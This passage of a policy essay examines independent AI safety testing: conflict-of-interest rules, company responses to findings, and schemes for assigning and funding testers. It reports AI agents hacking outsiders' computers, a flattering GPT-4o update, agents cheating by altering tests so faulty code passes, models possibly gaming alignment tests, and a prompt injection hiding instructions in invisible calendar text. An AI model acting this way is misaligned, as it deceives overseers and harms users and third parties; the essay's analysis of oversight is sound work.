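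The investigation's effect on OpenAI is harder to determine. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. OpenAI also widened its internal monitoring around the time outside testers found gaps in it. But the incident itself probably had more effect than the report about it, since a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has plenty of reasons to slow down even without an investigation.

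Public criticism led to at least one correction after those incidents. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the cases in which Claude hacked outsiders. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from this claim. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

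### Short tests, late tests and ignored testers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety testing from months to days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true of checks for known problems, which a computer can repeat thousands of times, but it is less convincing for red-teaming, because people need time to think of new attacks.

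Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That August, TIME reported that Google had given the model to the British government's AI Security Institute only after the release. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. It had also described the March release as experimental, but the public could already use the model, so anything the institute found would have come too late to protect the first users.

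OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the clearest case of a company overruling its testers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it. People quickly noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that it had made the wrong decision and promised to give testers' concerns more weight.

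OpenAI's original decision was understandable, because the testers had only a vague impression and the company had numbers that pointed the other way. But the testers were right, and it took public ridicule to get the result their warning should have produced. This fits the claim that companies respond to embarrassment. It also shows that testers are more likely to be heard if they can turn an impression into a measurement.

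A company can also decide that a reported flaw isn't its responsibility. In September 2025, the security firm FireTail told Google that an attacker could hide instructions to Gemini in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google declined to treat this as a security flaw, saying that it depended on social engineering (tricking a person). ChatGPT and Claude resisted the same attack in FireTail's tests, so a defence was evidently possible. Google's explanation is also odd because the user can't see the hidden instructions, although a company with thousands of reports has to prioritise.

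### Steps that cost money

In October 2026, Amodei answered critics who doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety by listing steps it had taken at substantial commercial cost, including delaying its Mythos model and adding strict biological safeguards. He said Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards partly because of worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people with dangerous biological work. If so, tests led a company to make its product less useful to some customers. Feffer and colleagues did not find this kind of evidence in their six exercises.

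The tests may not have been the only reason. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly and doubts that any of them was a scheme, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei was also defending the company in public and could choose which decisions to list.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not run its filters against biological weapons on 133 million chats with contractors during the eleven months ending in April 2026. Testers using the public product could not have noticed this gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed there that it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

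These disclosures are hard to explain as publicity, because no outside tester had exposed the filter gap and a company that published only what flattered it would have kept quiet. They also show how much an outside red team can miss when a company's mistakes are in systems the team never sees.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticism prompted Amodei's list, pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and Anthropic may well need some when its rivals have made no such promise. But the change makes adverse findings less powerful. Under a fixed commitment, an evaluator who showed that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate could have triggered a pause. Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence on misalignment inadequate, but Anthropic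 was free to publish their review and continue without pausing.

### Comparing companies in public

Customers can put pressure on a company that ignores its testers, but only if they can tell whose models are worse. METR tried not to invite comparisons in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest hid which company had made each model. Gray Swan took the opposite approach in early December 2026, when it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One set of results shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating could mean, for instance, altering a test so that a faulty program passes.

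| Model | Company | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Figures like these are much easier for a customer to use than a long report with redactions. A business choosing an agent to work unsupervised would have good reason to avoid one that cheats in half its runs. The company with the worst result can't excuse itself by saying that all AI models have this problem, because some have much less of it. Google's two models are far apart, so a customer should compare individual models, not just companies.

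A ranking can also give a company the wrong incentive. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught their models to game alignment tests. A company could train its agents on situations like Gray Swan's 25 scenarios until they stopped cheating there, without making them more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan could make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often.

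One of Gray Swan's founders sits on the board of OpenAI, which came first. That does not make the result wrong, and other testers could check it by running the same public models on their own scenarios. They can't do this with METR's findings about systems inside a company. In early December the tracker was days old, too new to have changed what any company did. If Grok's score falls sharply in the next few months, both on the tracker and on other people's tests of cheating, that would be good evidence that public comparison works.

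### Which claims about reputation survive

Test findings sometimes change what companies do. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in response to test findings, and METR's reviews led to small corrections that Anthropic might not have made by itself.

The claim that companies publicise and act on findings selectively is somewhat weaker now, because Anthropic voluntarily published unflattering facts and allowed METR to criticise its evidence. But companies have mostly made changes that were easy, or that an incident or public anger had already made necessary. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is the best counterexample, though Anthropic has not attributed the delay to an outside tester. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a release that a company cancelled because of an outsider's finding, with the finding made public.

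METR's October review shows how easily the public could come to trust the tests too much. "METR agrees that the risk is low" accurately summarizes its main conclusion but leaves out that METR thought the evidence was poor. None of these cases shows whether the public does trust the tests too much, since that depends on what people believe about them.

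## Written rules on testers' conflicts of interest

Readers who can't verify a tester's findings can still check the rules the tester followed. Those rules are starting to matter in law. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". Someone will have to decide who counts as independent, which was the subject of a workshop reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

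### What AEF-1 forbids and what it only wants disclosed

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, says it co-developed the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed. These organisations know the practical difficulties, but they also had little reason to write a rule that would disqualify themselves.

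The table lists the main requirements, based on SecureBio's account of how it complies, Transluce's policy, and the passages Bak-Coleman quotes in his critique.

| Subject | What AEF-1 demands | What an evaluator may accept but should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough access and resources for the evaluation | Gaps in access, and how they affect the conclusions |
| Control | The tested company has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Shares in the evaluator that a competitor of the company owns |
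| Payment | No payment depends on the results | Ordinary fees |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator publishes a policy and follows it | Staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor |
| Editorial freedom | The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording | Limits that sensitive information places on what it can describe |
| Redaction | The company can't remove results because they are unfavourable | Removal of confidential or dangerous material, and whether it matters to the conclusions |

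AEF-1 strictly limits the company's power over the evaluator but sets fairly loose limits on the evaluator's other ties. For example, it allows a company to pay for its own assessment. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, while METR refuses fees. The standard permits all three positions, provided the evaluator tells readers about any payment.

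The standard also gives more guidance on how to write a report than on whether it will be published. SecureBio lists publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's as an addition to AEF-1, meant to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

Evaluators can answer a checklist of specific questions and attach it to their report. This makes reports easier to compare and awkward subjects harder to overlook. But a reader may take reassuring answers to mean that the evaluator has no conflicts, when they only mean that it has none of the conflicts on the list.

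### What the evaluators' own policies add

AEF-1 leaves each evaluator to write its own conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce requires staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation to report potential conflicts. It always bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, including through a spouse, partner or dependent. For other conflicts, it can remove the person from the evaluation or have colleagues check their work more closely. Alongside its results, Transluce discloses any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

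METR's policy uses a broader test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. This can cover a close friendship or a bitter resignation, which a list of shareholdings would not reveal. However, METR has to guess what the outsider would think, and people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently. METR says it will mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

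*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for the whole field, with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Some of the co-authors are from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which would find it harder to recruit under these rules, though the paper says that co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

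OpenAI also has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. A cooling-off period could protect trade secrets by stopping assessors from moving to Anthropic or Google, or protect their judgement by stopping them from moving to OpenAI. OpenAI has much less reason to want the second kind.

### The rules for accountants and medical authors

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides when an accountant is independent enough to audit a company that sells shares to the public. Under its general test, in Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, an accountant qualifies only if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement. This closely resembles METR's test, but an accountant who fails the SEC's test can't do the audit, even after disclosing the conflict.

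The SEC adds specific prohibitions:

- Members of the audit team and their spouses, partners and dependents may not own any shares in the client, however few. Transluce's rule applies only to "significant" interests.
- A former employee of the client may not take part in an audit of any period in which they worked there.
- An audit team member's parent, sibling or child may not have a job at the client that influences its accounts.
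- If someone from the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting too soon, generally within about a year, the whole accounting firm loses its independence from that client.

The last rule gives the firm a strong reason to care where its staff work next. The lead partner on an audit must also hand over the role after five years, which limits how close the auditor and the company can become. Yet the SEC allows the audited company to pay the auditor, so METR is stricter than an accounting firm about fees, though more flexible about staff.

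Medical journals mostly rely on disclosure. Authors who complete the standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) disclose financial ties from the past 36 months and support for the work itself from any period. The committee also recognises that friendships, rivalries and strong beliefs can cause conflicts. Authors with such ties can still publish, but the committee expects editors to withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict.

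The scientific journal *PNAS* requires disclosure of competing interests from the past 48 months. In December 2026, that period goes back almost exactly to the launch of ChatGPT, so an AI evaluator under this rule would have to disclose nearly any relevant job held since then.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman published his first article on the AI Evaluator Forum's members, people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. That standard runs to about 19 pages, whereas the ICMJE's policy takes about one. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that despite its length, the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. He counts 39 references, nearly all about AI, and says that about a third are self-citations.

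His best objection concerns time. The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who resigned from the company last week can answer no, and so can one who has just finished a consulting contract or has a job offer waiting. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- During METR's study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist still said "No" to simultaneous employment.
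- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and appears among the contributors to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

METR's "No" was accurate, and METR dealt with the job discussions openly elsewhere in the same report. METR's own policy therefore worked better than the checklist. The Cunningham case is harder to defend because a former employer is among the first things a reader would want to know about, even if nothing suggests that it affected his work.

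AEF-1 does contain a broader requirement, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which could be read to cover recent jobs and pending offers. METR helped to write the standard and evidently didn't read it that way, because it didn't list Cunningham's old job. A question that covered a stated number of months would remove the doubt.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by a rival. The wording he quotes would not stop Anthropic from controlling an evaluator that was testing OpenAI, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held. His example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested before OpenAI chose it as an assessor. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

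The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter has since partly closed this gap, because its ban on company ownership also covers rivals. Another solution comes from medicine, where, according to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

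Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate it. AEF-1 addresses shares that belong to a spouse, partner or dependent, but he says none of its specific questions would cover the sister's. The SEC's ban on owning shares doesn't normally extend to siblings either, but its rule on relatives' jobs does, and AEF-1 could borrow that. Friends and former colleagues are harder to cover because "friend" can't be defined precisely. METR's outsider test probably suits them better than a checklist.

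Bak-Coleman's fourth objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. This is true, and more disclosure wouldn't help much, since nearly every evaluator who needs access has the same conflict. Securities law addresses a similar problem by making it hard to dismiss an auditor quietly. A public company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the auditor must say whether it agrees with that description. AI companies could promise to do the same when they stop working with an evaluator. An evaluator that lost access after a harsh report could then at least say publicly why it thought this had happened.

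Finally, Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce discloses more than he says the standard requires, because it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees. But it counts only people who were employees when they donated, so the figure would omit outside investors and an engineer who resigned shortly before donating and still held millions of dollars in shares. An evaluator can't investigate every small donor, and anyone with a pension may own a little of Google or Microsoft. But it could reasonably ask the few donors who supply a large part of its budget whether they directly own shares in an AI company.

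### One evaluator under three sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator called Ines worked on safety training at an AI company until eight months ago. Her brother still works there and runs the team that tests models before release. She is discussing a job with the company but has no offer, and she owns no shares in it. An evaluation organisation now asks her to test the safeguards on the company's new model, which the company began training ten months ago.

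The securities rules are about accounts, so the middle column applies the nearest equivalent.

| Tie | AEF-1 | SEC and audit rules | Medical journal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the company eight months ago | No specific question, but arguably a potential conflict to disclose | Excluded, because the company started the model while she worked there | Disclose, since eight months is well within three or four years |
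| Brother tests models there | No specific question about his job, but arguably disclose | Excluded, because he helps produce the results she would check | Disclose as a personal relationship |
| Discussing a job | No specific question, but arguably disclose | She must tell her firm, which takes her off the audit and reviews her work | Disclose as a relevant interest |
| Result | She may do the test | She may not do the test | She may do the test and publish, with all three ties listed |

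Ines could truthfully answer no to the AEF-1 checklist question about whether she works for the company. A careful evaluator would still disclose all three ties under the general requirement, and the outcome would be much the same as at a journal. But an evaluator that overlooked this requirement could attach a checklist showing no conflicts and believe it had complied.

Under the securities rules, Ines's old job would no longer exclude her if the company had started the model six months ago, because she would not be judging anything made while she was there. If her brother sold subscriptions, his job would probably not matter either. The job discussions would still disqualify her. If she turned down the new job, she could return to other work for the client once her firm had determined that she could be objective.

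Transluce's policy would not automatically exclude Ines, because she neither works for the company nor owns part of it. She would have to report her ties, and Transluce would then either remove her or supervise her more closely. METR would have to act under its own test, because a reasonable outsider would surely trust the assessment less on learning that Ines was checking her brother's work while hoping to join him. Either organisation might well reach the same answer as the SEC, but readers would have to rely on its managers to do so.

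Journals can be more lenient than the SEC because other scientists can often repeat a study. Few people can repeat an audit, which relies on a company's private records. By the same reasoning, a line about Ines's background would be enough if she found a jailbreak in a public chatbot. If she were one of three people allowed to examine an unreleased model and found nothing wrong, the case for giving the work to somebody else would be much stronger.

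Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations than advisers in a short experiment do, but readers of an AI report may find it just as hard to know how much to discount the findings.

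### How many testers strict rules would leave

Strict exclusion would remove some of the people best able to test AI systems. Most people who understand how a frontier AI company trains and monitors its models learned it by working at one. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, who worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in 2024. A four-year ban would have kept them from auditing OpenAI until 2028, and by then much of what they knew about its systems would be out of date.

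Evaluation teams are also small. Removing one person from METR's study of Anthropic could have meant dropping part of the research. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, but they also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Those aims conflict in the short term, because the fastest way to find qualified auditors is to hire them from AI companies. They suggest that organisations without enough expertise subcontract or form consortia, which would let one group replace another's conflicted specialist, provided the replacement doesn't have the same ties.

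A ban on former employees would exclude the company's critics as well as its friends. Someone who resigned in protest over safety might be biased against the company, but would also be unusually willing to test things it didn't want tested. A company that approves its evaluators' staff, as OpenAI does with Transluce, could use a strict rule to keep out someone it feared. The rule would be safer if the evaluation organisation applied it and published its reasons, without naming the person if necessary.

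The heart associations' compromise may suit AI testing better than a complete ban. A former employee like Ines could tell the team which monitors tended to fail and which records to request, since such tips are easy to check. Colleagues without her ties would decide how serious each problem was, when to stop looking and what to write, because a hope of employment could influence her decisions on these matters without her noticing. The team would keep most of her expertise, but would need enough other people who understood her tips to make those decisions without her.

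## Having someone other than the company choose and pay the testers

Rules on conflicts of interest leave the company free to choose its testers, pay them and replace them for the next test. So even a tester who has no shares in the company, and no relatives or job prospects there, has a reason to keep it happy.

Credit-rating agencies had the same reason to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate bundles of mortgages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the ratings, which turned out to be far too generous. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites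 a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so they helped create one. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The state already had rules against conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, and many auditors were evidently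 skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment began in 2009 and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
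- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned than at those that had hired them. This suggests the auditors' incentives mattered more than their character.

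About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

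The improvement came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think each change depended on the others. Auditors could have pocketed a higher fee without doing more work, and with repeat measurements alone, they would still have wanted a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

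The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them. Gujarat nonetheless adopted much of the system. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, and that factories pay a fixed price.

### What AI testing could copy

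| Feature | In Gujarat | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Dozens of audit firms did similar work | Possible, but few testers may be qualified for a particular danger |
| Fixed fee from a pool | The researchers could estimate the cost of an audit | Possible, but a thorough search for unknown flaws has no obvious price |
| Repeat measurements | A second team sampled the same pipe or chimney | Easy for a reported jailbreak, hard for a clean result |
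| Pay for accuracy | The bonus depended on the repeat measurements | Difficult unless somebody knows which flaws the model has |
| Penalties | The regulator could close a factory | Mostly missing |

Random assignment would address the conflict most directly, because a company that doesn't choose its testers can't reward tactful ones with another contract. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated AI safety evaluation organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. These people specialise, so a random draw for an expert in hidden deception might have only two or three candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. This would suit AI companies, but it would also give testers more time to form friendships with company staff.

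Repeating a test that found no flaws proves little, because the second red team may miss the same flaw as the first. Planting a flaw would be a better check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Organisers could similarly train a flaw into one copy of a model and count how many teams find it. Apollo Research and OpenAI did something similar when they trained models with known aims to check their method.

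Kalkar and colleagues propose a related check, in which evaluators would take proficiency tests that they couldn't distinguish from ordinary work. The results could also help set a tester's pay. Paying for each flaw reported would encourage padded reports, and Kalkar and colleagues would forbid it.

A central pool would not by itself give testers access. Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, but most AI companies can decline to admit an evaluator. Even METR, which takes no fees, has to stay on good terms with the companies. A pool would do little to reduce this dependence unless companies also had to admit whichever tester it sent and provide the access the test required.

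### Who would choose instead

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that companies could set up without waiting for a law. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

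Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should provide the initial money. This would let the fund start sooner, but a company that disliked the findings could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

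Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay. A designation body, either public or private, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) for particular kinds of work, and a separately governed administrator would manage the money. An assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The company pays a fee based on the expected amount and complexity of the work.
2. Licensed IVOs bid for the job. Each submits a plan that names the version of the system, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs.
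3. A committee rejects inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualify, it chooses by rotation or open competition.
4. The company may object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks expertise, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. The company and the designation body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of the scope, result and limitations.

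If the company refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The IVO can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding information. This plan addresses access much better than a voluntary fund would, but it needs several institutions that don't yet exist. Kalkar and Chowdhury are affiliated with Humane Intelligence PBC, which could benefit from a larger market for evaluation.

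Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and their internal use of AI. They define four levels of assurance so that a brief check isn't mistaken for a thorough one. Current practice reaches about the first level at best. The second requires more access and relies less on what the company says, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

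A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues haven't settled on who should pay the auditors, but they list insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as options. In January they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

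Insurers are an attractive choice to select and pay testers because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Two of the paper's co-authors are affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company, so they may have an interest in this option. Insurance would work better for ordinary business losses than for a worldwide catastrophe, which no insurer could pay for. An insurer might exclude catastrophes from the policy, and would then have little reason to pay anyone to test for them.

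Government institutes don't need the company's money. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, has far fewer resources. EY, an accounting firm that itself sells audits, notes that in May 2026 CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release. An executive order in June created a voluntary framework for such reviews.

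Under that order, the government will keep its test of AI models' cyberattack abilities classified so that adversaries can't learn which attacks it can detect. Tech Policy Press objects that companies will presumably learn their own models' scores while the public will not. A government test can be financially independent of the company even if the public learns almost nothing from it.

### The law and the promises in December 2026

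Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments of 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

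Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

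Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits, also wants rules for auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. That would suit an established firm, but the danger is real, since factories in Gujarat could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements.

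Some US states have gone further than the Accord, though mostly with laws that don't yet bind AI companies. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey, which covers the period up to October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Organisations can seek state designation as IVOs, but no company has to use one |
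| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | The state may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | A state commission studies whether to use IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Very large developers would face an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |
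| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft | IVOs licensed mainly by CAISI would audit frontier models twice a year, and some state laws would lose force |

California is setting up a process to approve testers but does not require companies to use them. Illinois requires the audits but names no authority to approve the auditors, who must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. If Illinois interprets "financially independent" strictly, an auditor that earned most of its income from one developer could fail to qualify.

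California will bar people and companies that are not on its register from offering AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California measures. A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluation both before and after a model's release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, the duty depends partly on whether the company can find qualified evaluators. That is reasonable while there are so few, but it gives companies an excuse not to look hard. As of their January paper, Meta and Chinese developers had not signed the code.

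Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would give evaluators' findings little force. Kalkar and colleagues report that the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The catastrophe would have to be one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A finding that a model regularly gave dangerous medical advice would not meet this threshold.

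The Next Web added in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove the risk in court. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Under this bill, a company could presumably shop for a lenient evaluator, a practice Anthropic has elsewhere proposed to prevent.

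In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Under such a law, a company could no longer end an evaluator's access by withdrawing its invitation, but whether evaluators could safely criticise the company would still depend on who chose them.

### Politics, delay and capture

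Taking the choice away from companies helps only if whoever makes it is harder to influence. Politicians can influence public testers because they control the budget and can change the rules. A draft of the June order gave the US government 90 days to review a model. PPC Land reports that President Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the result.

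There were good reasons to shorten the review, since three months is a long time to hold back a useful product. But the episode shows that companies can influence a public tester without paying it. Kalkar and colleagues think the body that licenses IVOs may need protection from political changes, and note that it could be private, like the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight body they propose, so that no single president could control it. The governments would first have to agree on how it should work.

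Delay is a problem even without political interference. Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, according to a figure cited by Kalkar and colleagues. Inviting bids, checking conflicts and hearing the company's objections could easily take that long. The administrator could avoid this by assigning a team to a company for two years and setting aside the money in advance. At the start of each year, Gujarat's auditors learned which factories they would visit. AI testers could likewise have their contracts and security clearances ready before the next model existed. Kalkar and colleagues also want a reserve for incidents and repeat tests, which the companies could not veto.

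Companies might reasonably object that an assigned tester knows less than the one they would have chosen. A team that has spent a year with a company's monitoring tools will probably find more in the first week of a new test than newcomers will. Long assignments would preserve some of that knowledge, and an assigned team could hire the previous testers as advisers. Brundage and colleagues also propose recruiting academics and letting specialists without credentials take part in limited roles.

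Pay is another obstacle for public bodies, which usually can't match AI companies' salaries. Brundage and colleagues want their proposed oversight body to be private, with government backing, partly so that it can pay more than a government agency. But the size of the UK institute's technical staff suggests that public service can attract people too.

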